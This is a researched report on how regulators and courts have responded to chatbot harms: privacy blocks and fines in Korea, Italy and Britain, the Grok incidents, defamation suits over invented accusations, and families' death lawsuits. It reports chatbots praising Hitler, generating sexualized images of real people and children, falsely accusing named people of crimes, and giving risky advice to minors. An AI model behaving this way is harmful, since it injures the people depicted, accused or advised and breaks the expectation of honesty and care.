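A regulator needs a legal power that fits the problem before it can restrict a chatbot, though unlike a company, it doesn't lose subscribers by doing so. When the first cases became public, few countries had laws written for chatbots. Data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, already had a power that fitted well enough, and they were the first to use it.

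### Why privacy regulators came first

The European Union's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including users' messages to a chatbot and personal details in the text used to train its model. The chatbot company needs a legal basis for each use of this data, such as consent or a contract with the user. It must also tell people what it does with their data and protect children's data with particular care. The company must be able to prove that it meets these requirements, so failing to show a legal basis is itself a breach.

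An authority can then order the company to stop processing the data, temporarily or permanently. Because a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, such an order in practice shuts the service down in that country. The order doesn't require proof that the chatbot injured anyone. The drawback is that the order has to be about data, even when the authority is worried about what the chatbot tells children.

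South Korea's Lee Luda case was an early example of this mismatch. In December 2020, the start-up Scatter Lab released Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. More than 750,000 people talked to it within weeks. Users published screenshots of Luda's slurs against lesbians and disabled people, and others noticed that it sometimes produced what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021.

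In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab, the company behind the chatbot Luda, 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The Commission found that Scatter Lab had used some 9.4 billion private messages from about 600,000 people, many of whom had uploaded chats with their partners to another of its apps to have their relationships assessed. The company's terms mentioned developing new services, but the Commission didn't accept this as consent to train a chatbot on the messages. Luda's slurs had caused much of the outcry, but the fine didn't cover them. Scatter Lab released a new version of Luda in 2022.

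### Italy and Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data on February 2, 2023. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that an initial review had pointed to risks to minors. Luka said minors couldn't use Replika, but the app didn't check anyone's age, and press tests and app store reviews described sexual replies to users who appeared to be children. The Garante found a breach of privacy law, reasoning that a child can't make a valid contract under Italian law, so Luka couldn't rely on a contract to justify using a child's data.

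Luka removed erotic role-play everywhere, which set off the user revolt described earlier. In June 2023 the Garante suspended its block on condition that Luka improve its age checks and privacy information.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million on April 10, 2025. According to *AI*, the Garante's press release of May 19, Luka had identified no legal basis for its data processing when the block began, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did not check users' ages at registration or during use. Technical tests showed that the age checks Luka had since added were still deficient in several respects. The Garante therefore also ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR, and it opened a second investigation into how the company had trained its model.

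An appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine. No ruling on the appeal appears to have become public by December 2026, so as far as is known, no court has confirmed or rejected the regulator's findings.

### Italy and ChatGPT

The ChatGPT case began on March 20, 2023, when a bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats. The Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports about the bug, according to its later decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On March 30, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off Italian users.

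On April 11 the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to have the ban lifted. ChatGPT returned on April 28 with a fuller privacy notice, a way for users to keep their chats out of training, and an age check. The investigation continued, and the order of events in the next year and a half decided the case:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT with no office in the EU |
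| March 24, 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| March 30, 2023 | The Garante imposes its temporary ban |
| January 26, 2024 | The Garante formally accuses OpenAI of breaches |
| February 15, 2024 | The Irish authority recognizes the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| November 2, 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| March 18, 2026 | The Court of Rome annuls the decision |

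The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to it, had shown no legal basis for training its models, had poorly explained how it used data, and had no system for checking ages. OpenAI had also failed to run an information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023. Besides the fine, the Garante ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

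OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. A year later it annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante had no authority to make it.

### The one-stop-shop rule

The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule puts one regulator in charge, to keep a company from facing separate cases over the same conduct in every country. If a company's main or only EU establishment is in Ireland, for example, the Irish authority leads on any processing that affects people in several countries. Other regulators can comment and object, but they can't normally issue their own fines. The rule doesn't apply to companies with no EU establishment. OpenAI had none in March 2023, so the Garante was free to act against it.

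The GDPR doesn't specify what happens if a company acquires an establishment partway through a case, so the Court of Rome relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Under the opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The judge, Damiana Colla, accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its formal case in January 2024, but found that it should have sent the file to Dublin once Ireland recognized OpenAI's subsidiary 20 days later.

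The Garante replied that it had referred the continuing breaches to Ireland and kept only those that had ended before February 2024. It pointed out that the Board had said its opinion concerned "mainly" continuing breaches. Colla answered that "mainly" doesn't mean "only". If jurisdiction depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the breach before deciding which authority could examine it. Other European authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

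Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that the ruling may leave no regulator able to punish the violations. The court denied Italy jurisdiction over violations that had already ended, without showing that Ireland could punish conduct from before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. The clearest example is the unreported data breach. PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that OpenAI's 72 hours to report it ran out before the Irish subsidiary existed. Christakis and Monga warn that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could use the same route by opening an EU office shortly before the first fine.

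The court's reading fits the opinion's wording better, since the opinion refers to "any" pending proceeding. But the critics are right that the result is a serious problem, because a rule meant to give each company one regulator is hard to defend if it sometimes leaves a company with none. The European Court of Justice could settle the point, but the Rome judgment came from a single judge at first instance, and in June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

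There is little evidence that OpenAI planned this outcome. It created the subsidiary four days after the bug, which left little time to devise a legal escape. PPC Land (2026) notes that the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

### Whether anything survived

The ruling neither cleared OpenAI nor confirmed the Garante's findings, because Colla never considered whether the company had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which summed up Europe's record as "one fine, zero survivors", was wrong to say that the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision. It was written the day after the ruling, before the court had published its reasons.

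The phrase "one fine" also leaves out Replika, so it is correct only for the launch of ChatGPT. The Garante's findings against Luka, Replika's developer, describe the app as it was on February 2, 2023, just over two months after ChatGPT's launch. By the end of 2026, there was no public sign that the €5 million fine had been overturned. The Rome ruling probably wouldn't help Luka much, because Luka is an American company and the one-stop-shop rule would protect it only if it had gained an EU establishment before the Garante's final decision in April 2025.

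Even for ChatGPT, the fine is a poor measure of what the Garante achieved. According to the same article, OpenAI had added the privacy notice, the training opt-out and the age check within weeks of the ban. The article takes the view that the company would not have made such changes voluntarily. That is hard to prove, since a fast-growing company would probably have improved its privacy settings at some point. But OpenAI made these changes from the regulator's list, in the month when it was shut out of a large market, so the ban very likely explains at least their timing.

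The changes varied in quality. The opt-out gave users a real choice about their chats. OpenAI's age check relied largely on what users said about themselves, and the company was still looking for a better way to identify minors in 2026. Replika's age checks were still deficient two years after its block. Both companies found it easier to add a notice or a setting than to identify children. The information campaign was the least successful change. The Garante ordered it twice, but it found that OpenAI had ignored the first order, and a court overturned the second.

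The Garante lost the ability to fine OpenAI over the launch, along with a precedent that could have guided other companies. It kept the power that had worked, which was to block a service temporarily. Colla listed urgent measures among the exceptions to the one-stop-shop rule, so a national authority can still step in for a short time when another country's regulator leads the case. A short block can force a company to negotiate long before a court rules on a fine.

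### Snapchat's My AI

British and American regulators investigated My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its messaging app Snapchat in 2023, but never blocked it. Many of Snapchat's users are teenagers. Soon after the launch, the chatbot gave testers posing as minors advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and on having sex for the first time with a much older adult.

In October 2023 Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over its chatbot, My AI. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's privacy risks before launch, especially to children aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering My AI in Britain until it had properly assessed those risks. Snap produced a more thorough assessment in response, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a penalty.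 The decision did not establish that My AI gave teenagers good advice.

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the FTC relies mostly on its power over unfair and deceptive practices. In January 2025, days before a change of administration, it announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap over My AI to the Justice Department, citing alleged risks and harm to young users. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the agency's chairman that month, objected to the referral. Snap replied that the complaint identified no tangible harm. That defense would have helped Snap little against the ICO, which had to show only that the company's risk assessment was inadequate. The Justice Department announced no lawsuit in the following months, but Utah later sued Snap partly over My AI.

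### Grok's extremist posts

Users of the social network X can prompt Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in a public thread, where everyone can read its answer.

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt and promised to publish its prompts. In July, after xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior". It said that an update, active for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo users' posts even when they were extremist. xAI accepted more blame than it had in May, since it had made this update itself.

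Officials' reactions were limited, and none removed Grok from a whole country. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission. In November, after Grok repeated a Holocaust denier's claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz, Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X.

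### The sexualized images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. AI Forensics, a European research group, studied images from the week after Christmas and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reports. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, which cites The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

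Some of the images showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center projected that figure from a sample and counted sexualized images of children, some of which may be legal, but even if only a small fraction were illegal, that would be many crimes.

X first blamed its users. In an early January post quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), its safety account threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. xAI sent reporters an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". On January 9 X limited image requests in public threads to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such pictures, but the function remained. By January 16 X had promised to stop Grok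 from "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Threatening users could never have been enough, because Grok made the pictures and X could have made it refuse.

Three countries acted against Grok without waiting for that promise. Indonesia restricted access on January 10, and its communication minister, Meutya Hafid, said the aim was to protect "women, children and the larger community" from fake pornography, Fortune (2026) reported. Malaysia followed within a day. It had already warned X and objected that the company's safeguards relied mostly on users reporting images after they appeared, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization. The Philippines announced a ban on January 15, treating the function as a form of online child sexual abuse.

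RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the three governments acted to protect safety and rights and to hold the platform accountable, not to police morals. Officials gave the same explanation for the blocks. It is hard to test, because a government that opposes pornography in general and one that cares about consent would both have had reason to block Grok.

The blocks were short. Malaysia lifted its restriction in the second half of January. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that all three countries had restored access by January 26, but Tech Digest's *Indonesia reinstates Musk’s Grok chatbot under strict supervision*, drawing on Reuters, dates Indonesia's decision to three weeks after its block, around the end of the month. X had committed in writing to Indonesia to take specific steps to prevent abuse. The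 ministry said it would keep verifying these steps and could ban Grok again if it found violations, according to Marketing-Interactive.

### Where the Grok investigations stand

Britain and the EU chose to investigate, and neither had reached a decision by early December 2026.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal case on January 12. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a site. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) said the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of the effect on free expression.

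The same update described a large gap in the Online Safety Act. The Act covers images that users share with each other on X, but it generally doesn't cover a private exchange between one user and a chatbot unless the chatbot searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Privacy law, which had been applied to Luda five years earlier, still covered parts of a chatbot that the newer Act didn't. The ICO opened a case that day into both X and xAI, asking whether Grok had used personal data lawfully and had proper safeguards.

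In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had discovered that users of some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. This fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had met its duties to children. It promised another update by the end of the year.

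The European Commission opened its case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It will examine whether X did this before adding Grok's functions in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026) reports that X must keep its internal records about Grok until at least the end of 2026.

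The case against X looks strong. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although Grok was built into the network. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Yet on December 3, more than ten months after the Commission opened its case, there was still no outcome, and the US government was pressing Europe to enforce the Act less. An EU ban on "nudification" tools had begun to apply the day before. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban will achieve much if regulators don't enforce existing rules.

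Ireland's data protection authority has had quicker results with Grok on the narrower matter of training data, rather than the images Grok generates. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on EU users' public posts, and the Cross-Border Data Forum article reports that X agreed to a permanent halt within weeks. In November 2026 the authority asked X to stop training models on information about other people that an AI agent called Grok Bot had gathered, and X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

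### Why blocking came faster than after deaths

Indonesia blocked Grok about two weeks after the pictures began to spread. No government is known to have blocked Chai after the Belgian user's death in 2023, or Character.AI or ChatGPT after the deaths that led to American lawsuits.

Evidence was much easier to obtain about Grok's pictures than about a user's death, because officials could see the pictures and researchers could count them without a family's help. New pictures were also still appearing, so a block could prevent more. When a family goes public about a death, a block can't help the person who died, and officials have to judge whether other users face a similar danger.

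The law also made sexual images easier to act on than suicides. In many countries a sexual image of a child is illegal in itself, and so is sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, so an official needs only the picture as evidence. After a suicide, the chatbot's words may have been cruel or reckless without being illegal, and someone must still show that they contributed to the death. Ofcom's account of the Online Safety Act suggests that most such conversations would fall outside the regulator's powers.

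Location also matters, because most of the publicized deaths occurred in the United States, where no regulator can simply order a chatbot offline as the Garante did and where families turned to the courts. That doesn't explain the Belgian case, since Belgium's data protection authority has the same GDPR powers as Italy's. It could have asked whether Chai had a legal basis for processing a vulnerable man's messages, much as the Garante had asked about children on Replika a few weeks earlier. The power to block a chatbot is evidently not enough if an authority doesn't see a death as a data protection matter.

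## Defamation claims over false statements about people

People whom a chatbot wrongly calls criminals can sue for defamation without waiting for a regulator to act, under long-established laws against false statements that damage someone's reputation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh counted only nine such suits over AI output in US courts by June 2026. The table lists the best-known complaints, including some that never became lawsuits.

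| Complaint | False statement at issue | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, OpenAI (Australia, 2023) | Went to prison for bribery | Abandoned without a ruling |
| Mark Walters, OpenAI (2023) | Accused of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Jeffery Battle, Microsoft (2023) | Convicted in a terrorism case | Court case paused for private arbitration |
| Wolf River Electric, Google (2025) | Faced a suit by the state | No judgment known |
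| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, OpenAI (Norway, 2025) | Murdered two of his sons | No public decision known |
| Robby Starbuck, Meta (2025) | Took part in the Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| James Keene, Google (2025) | Serving life for three murders | Part of the case is proceeding |
| Robby Starbuck, Google (2025) | Rape, a shooting and other crimes | Proceeding |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn, Google (2025) | Accused of sexual misconduct | No lawsuit; Google restricted the model |
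| Two publishers, Google (Germany, 2026) | Linked to scams | Injunction; Google said it would appeal |

### How a model comes to accuse someone

A language model writes text that is likely to follow from the conversation so far. If a user asks it to summarize a legal complaint it can't open, it can still produce something that looks like a summary, because legal complaints resemble one another. They have a plaintiff, a defendant and an accusation, and the model can easily name someone connected with the subject as the defendant.

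OpenAI researchers argued in September 2025 that chatbots make some false statements because of how developers train and test models. A stranger's birthday fits no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts, and much the same is true of whether a little-known person has a criminal record. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

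Chatbots sometimes base false accusations on real information. Hood, the mayor of a shire near Melbourne, had helped expose bribery at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, but ChatGPT described him as one of the culprits. News reports about the crimes mention his name, so the model probably learned to associate him with them without learning that he had helped expose them. Microsoft's Bing merged information about Battle, an Air Force veteran, with information about a similarly named man convicted in a terrorism case. The eighth and ninth suits in Volokh's count allege that AI summaries of real documents exaggerated the accusations in them, which is also a common complaint against newspapers.

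### What an American plaintiff must prove

The details vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to prove a false statement of fact, publication to someone else, fault and damage. Courts developed these tests for human writers and editors, and all of them are awkward to apply to chatbots.

A statement counts as a factual claim only if a reasonable reader would take it as one. An obvious joke doesn't count, and AI companies argue that an answer with a warning about errors doesn't either.

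To prove publication, a defamation plaintiff must show that at least one other person read the false statement. Plaintiffs may struggle to do this because a chatbot composes a new answer for each user, usually in private, and others may not have seen the same accusation. Finding a falsehood by typing in one's own name doesn't show that anyone else saw it.

The test for fault depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable one would. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When no person has reviewed a chatbot's answer, it is hard to say whose knowledge counts.

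Damage can include lost business, a worse reputation or emotional distress. Some states presume damage when the false statement accuses someone of a crime. But a statement may cause no damage if its only reader was skeptical.

Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, has played little part in these cases so far. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion between Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, explains why it doesn't cover text that an AI system generates. Google didn't rely on the law when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's suit.

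### Walters v. OpenAI

In early May 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the gun news site AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the whole document, and it replied that it couldn't open links. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary in which Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation as its treasurer and chief financial officer.

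The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. (Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes the lawsuit itself as nonexistent, but ChatGPT invented only the accusation.)

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court declined to dismiss the case in January 2024, without explaining why. On May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

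Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the document and had given a knowledge cutoff date that was before the lawsuit began. A line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl also knew from experience that it made things up, and he established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

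Riehl was the only known reader, and he was unusually hard to mislead. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* says he sat on the foundation's board. OpenAI also argued that showing an answer to a user isn't publication, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, but Cason decided the case on three other grounds.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would make things up. Cason answered that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently and didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its precautions industry-leading. Cason also found that Walters, whose radio show had an audience of about 1.2 million per 15-minute segment, was a public figure. He therefore had to prove actual malice, a higher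 standard than the negligence he had failed to prove.

Walters conceded that he had suffered no damage. The ABA Journal reported that he also couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks *Walters v. OpenAI* was so weak a case that it offers only limited guidance. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by the industry's standards, since a company that large practically sets them. Tedone (2026) adds in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the decision depended on Georgia law and American free-speech principles. The decision helps a company whose user knew an accusation was false, but it helps much less when readers believed the accusation or the company had already heard that it was false.

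### The suits against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says its customers believed a false claim generated by Google's AI. It noticed canceled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers allegedly said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The state had never sued it. If a court decides that Wolf River isn't a public figure, the company may need to prove only negligence. Lost contracts are also much easier to value than a damaged reputation, so this may be the most dangerous American case for Google.

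Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, relies more on warnings he gave Google. He complained on X about falsehoods in 2023 and 2024, and sent Google two further notices on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between August 14 and October 17 of that year, including false claims that he had a criminal record and had sexually assaulted a minor. Google doesn't contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

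Google replied that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had failed to name "a single person who was actually misled", Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*. On July 24, 2026, the Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) explained that at this stage she had to assume Starbuck's allegations were true and ask only whether he could possibly win. She did not follow Walters because Cason had ruled on evidence, and nobody had yet gathered any in this case.

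Starbuck bases some of his allegations on what he says were responses from Google's AI: that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that its makers had engineered it to harm people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the second theory "sensational" but let it stand until the parties can investigate it. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, identifies this theory as a novel way to prove actual malice.

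A chatbot's confession is poor evidence of what Google knew. Starbuck's case depends on these tools making up facts and sources, and a model that tends to agree with its user could easily make up a confession too. The notices are better evidence because they could show that particular people at Google knew of the problem, but the court hasn't seen them. If they mentioned only older falsehoods, Google can argue that it couldn't have known what its software would make up next.

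Keene went to prison on a drug conviction and later helped the FBI investigate a suspected serial killer, a story that Apple TV dramatized in *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his allegation that in May 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The software may have confused him with the suspect, who is serving life.

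Keene says he complained that same month and that Google privately apologized for an unknown error. He alleges that in June 2026 an Overview still described him as serving a life sentence. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September. Keene's amended complaint, filed in October, adds newer statements, including one calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". That statement may be harder to prove false because he has a drug conviction. Like Starbuck, he must show actual malice, but repeating an error a year after a complaint is much better evidence of malice than a first mistake.

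### Germany and Norway

German law makes it easier to stop a falsehood than American law does. A plaintiff who asks only for an injunction doesn't have to prove negligence or financial loss. That helped two medium-sized publishers in Munich. According to UTS (2026), an Australian university, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to a search for their names, and that search returned an AI Overview that falsely linked them to fraud.

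After the publishers sent Google a formal warning, a search on February 10, 2026 still produced much the same answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. On May 28 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop. It reasoned that the Overview combined several sources into an answer that none of them contained, rather than only pointing to other people's pages. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* puts the maximum fine at €250,000 for each violation. Although temporary, the injunction is the only binding order against a company among the cases in the table. No ruling on an appeal appears to be public.

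Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, used privacy law instead of defamation law. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made the false claim more believable to a neighbor. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so noyb didn't need to show that anyone else had read the answer. An American defamation suit on the same facts would probably fail because the false statement must reach someone other than the person it describes.

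### What the companies changed

Newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT could search the web, and noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The group objected that the false information might remain inside the model even if users no longer saw it. Search doesn't prevent such errors in general, since AI Overviews make them even though they draw on web pages.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from writing some people's names. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write "Brian Hood" or "Jonathan Turley", a law professor it had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation. It also would not write "David Mayer", a name that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

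A name filter reliably blocks accusations against a person, but it also blocks every true statement about that person and anyone who shares the name. A teacher with a student named David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class register. People could also abuse the filter by putting a blocked name on a web page, which might keep ChatGPT from summarizing it.

Filters can also miss other versions of the product. Starbuck alleged that after he complained about the Capitol riot claim, Meta blocked his name in written answers, but its voice assistant kept repeating the falsehood. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologized publicly and admitted that the fix hadn't addressed the underlying problem. Starbuck agreed in the settlement to advise Meta on political bias in its AI, and no court decided whether Meta had defamed him.

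Google went further with Gemma, a small model meant for software developers. On October 30, 2025, Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to the company's chief executive that Gemma had falsely claimed that a state trooper had accused her of sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign. Her first campaign for the state senate was in 1998, and the links Gemma supplied didn't support the story. Within about two days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never intended Gemma to answer the public's factual questions.

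Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming service, and anyone who had downloaded it kept the same model. The removal made casual users less likely to see the accusation but didn't correct the model. Google gave up little, since Gemma wasn't its main chatbot. Google has kept AI Overviews running despite three of the disputes in the table, and removing that feature would change its search engine for everyone.

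### Whether a warning should be enough

The easiest fix is a disclaimer. In January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that AI Overviews couldn't have defamed a man there because, given the disclaimers, ordinary users wouldn't take the overviews as fact, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). When Durkin ruled on Keene's case, he found that the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

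Disclaimers arguably deserve some weight. No company can check every answer in advance, and Cason was right that liability for every error would make it very hard to offer a chatbot. An honest warning also helps readers. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that the Walters ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults.

But Google undermines its own argument when it defends the product. After the Munich ruling, its spokesperson said that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information", Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. If so, people have good reason to believe a typical answer, and they can't tell from a general warning which answers are wrong. The Munich court rejected the defense that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. If Wolf River's account is right, its customers canceled without checking.

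The warning also goes to the user rather than the person the answer is about. A user who reads it can decide how much to trust the answer, but Keene and Holmen can't protect themselves from a stranger who ignores it. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this type of lawsuit is pointless. Newspapers can't avoid liability by printing a notice on every page that it may contain mistakes.

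Courts would do better to treat a warning as evidence of what a particular reader would have believed. ChatGPT's warning to Riehl that it couldn't open the document he was asking about was far more informative than a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. A disclaimer should count least once the company has learned that a specific statement is false and has had time to correct it, because readers still don't know that it's false.

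## Lawsuits by families over deaths and injuries

A family suing over a death has to show that a chatbot's replies changed what a person did. That is harder than showing that a false statement reached someone who might believe it, as a defamation plaintiff must. As of October 25, 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets on a small app maker's website. No such ruling appears to have become public since.

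### How a case proceeds

The family's lawyers begin by filing a complaint that lists their allegations and the laws they rely on. After a death, the complaint usually combines a wrongful death claim, which seeks compensation for the relatives' own loss, with a survival action, which pursues claims the dead person could have brought.

The company then normally asks the judge to dismiss the case. As in Starbuck's suit against Google, the judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true. A family that gets past this step hasn't proved anything yet, but it can demand evidence such as internal emails, safety tests and complete chat logs, while the company can ask for medical records and messages to friends. Either side can then ask the judge to decide without a trial, as OpenAI successfully did against Mark Walters. Otherwise the case goes to trial, unless the two sides settle.

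Most of the families rely on product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product. In its strict form, the maker can be liable even if it was careful, so the dispute is over whether the product was defective. Lawyers often try to prove a defect by describing a safer design the company could have used or a warning it could have given.

Families usually add a negligence claim, which also requires them to show that the company owed the user a duty of care. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's suicide. The usual exception is a party that had custody of the person who died, such as a hospital.

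Under either theory, the family must also persuade a jury that the defect or carelessness more likely than not contributed substantially to the death, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable.

### The Setzer case

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death led to the only detailed ruling so far on how these rules apply to a chatbot. The account below comes from her complaint, as summarized in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). Judge Anne Conway had to treat the account as true, and no jury ever decided whether it was.

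Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, often romantically and sometimes sexually, and also with a chatbot presented as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. His parents took him to a real therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about the app and thought social media was to blame.

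On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and wrote to his favorite character that he would come home to her. The character replied, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." He died by suicide moments later. (Conway's order gives the year as 2025, evidently a slip, since Garcia sued in October 2024.)

In the last messages that Conway quotes, neither Sewell nor the character mentions death. Garcia's lawyers could have argued that the character encouraged Sewell. The company could have answered that the reply merely continued a love story, and that the software had not detected what "home" meant to him. This ambiguity may be why Garcia's case focused more on how the company had designed the app than on any one reply.

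She sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. According to her complaint, the founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, but the company refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. In August 2024 Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its technology, and Google rehired both founders.

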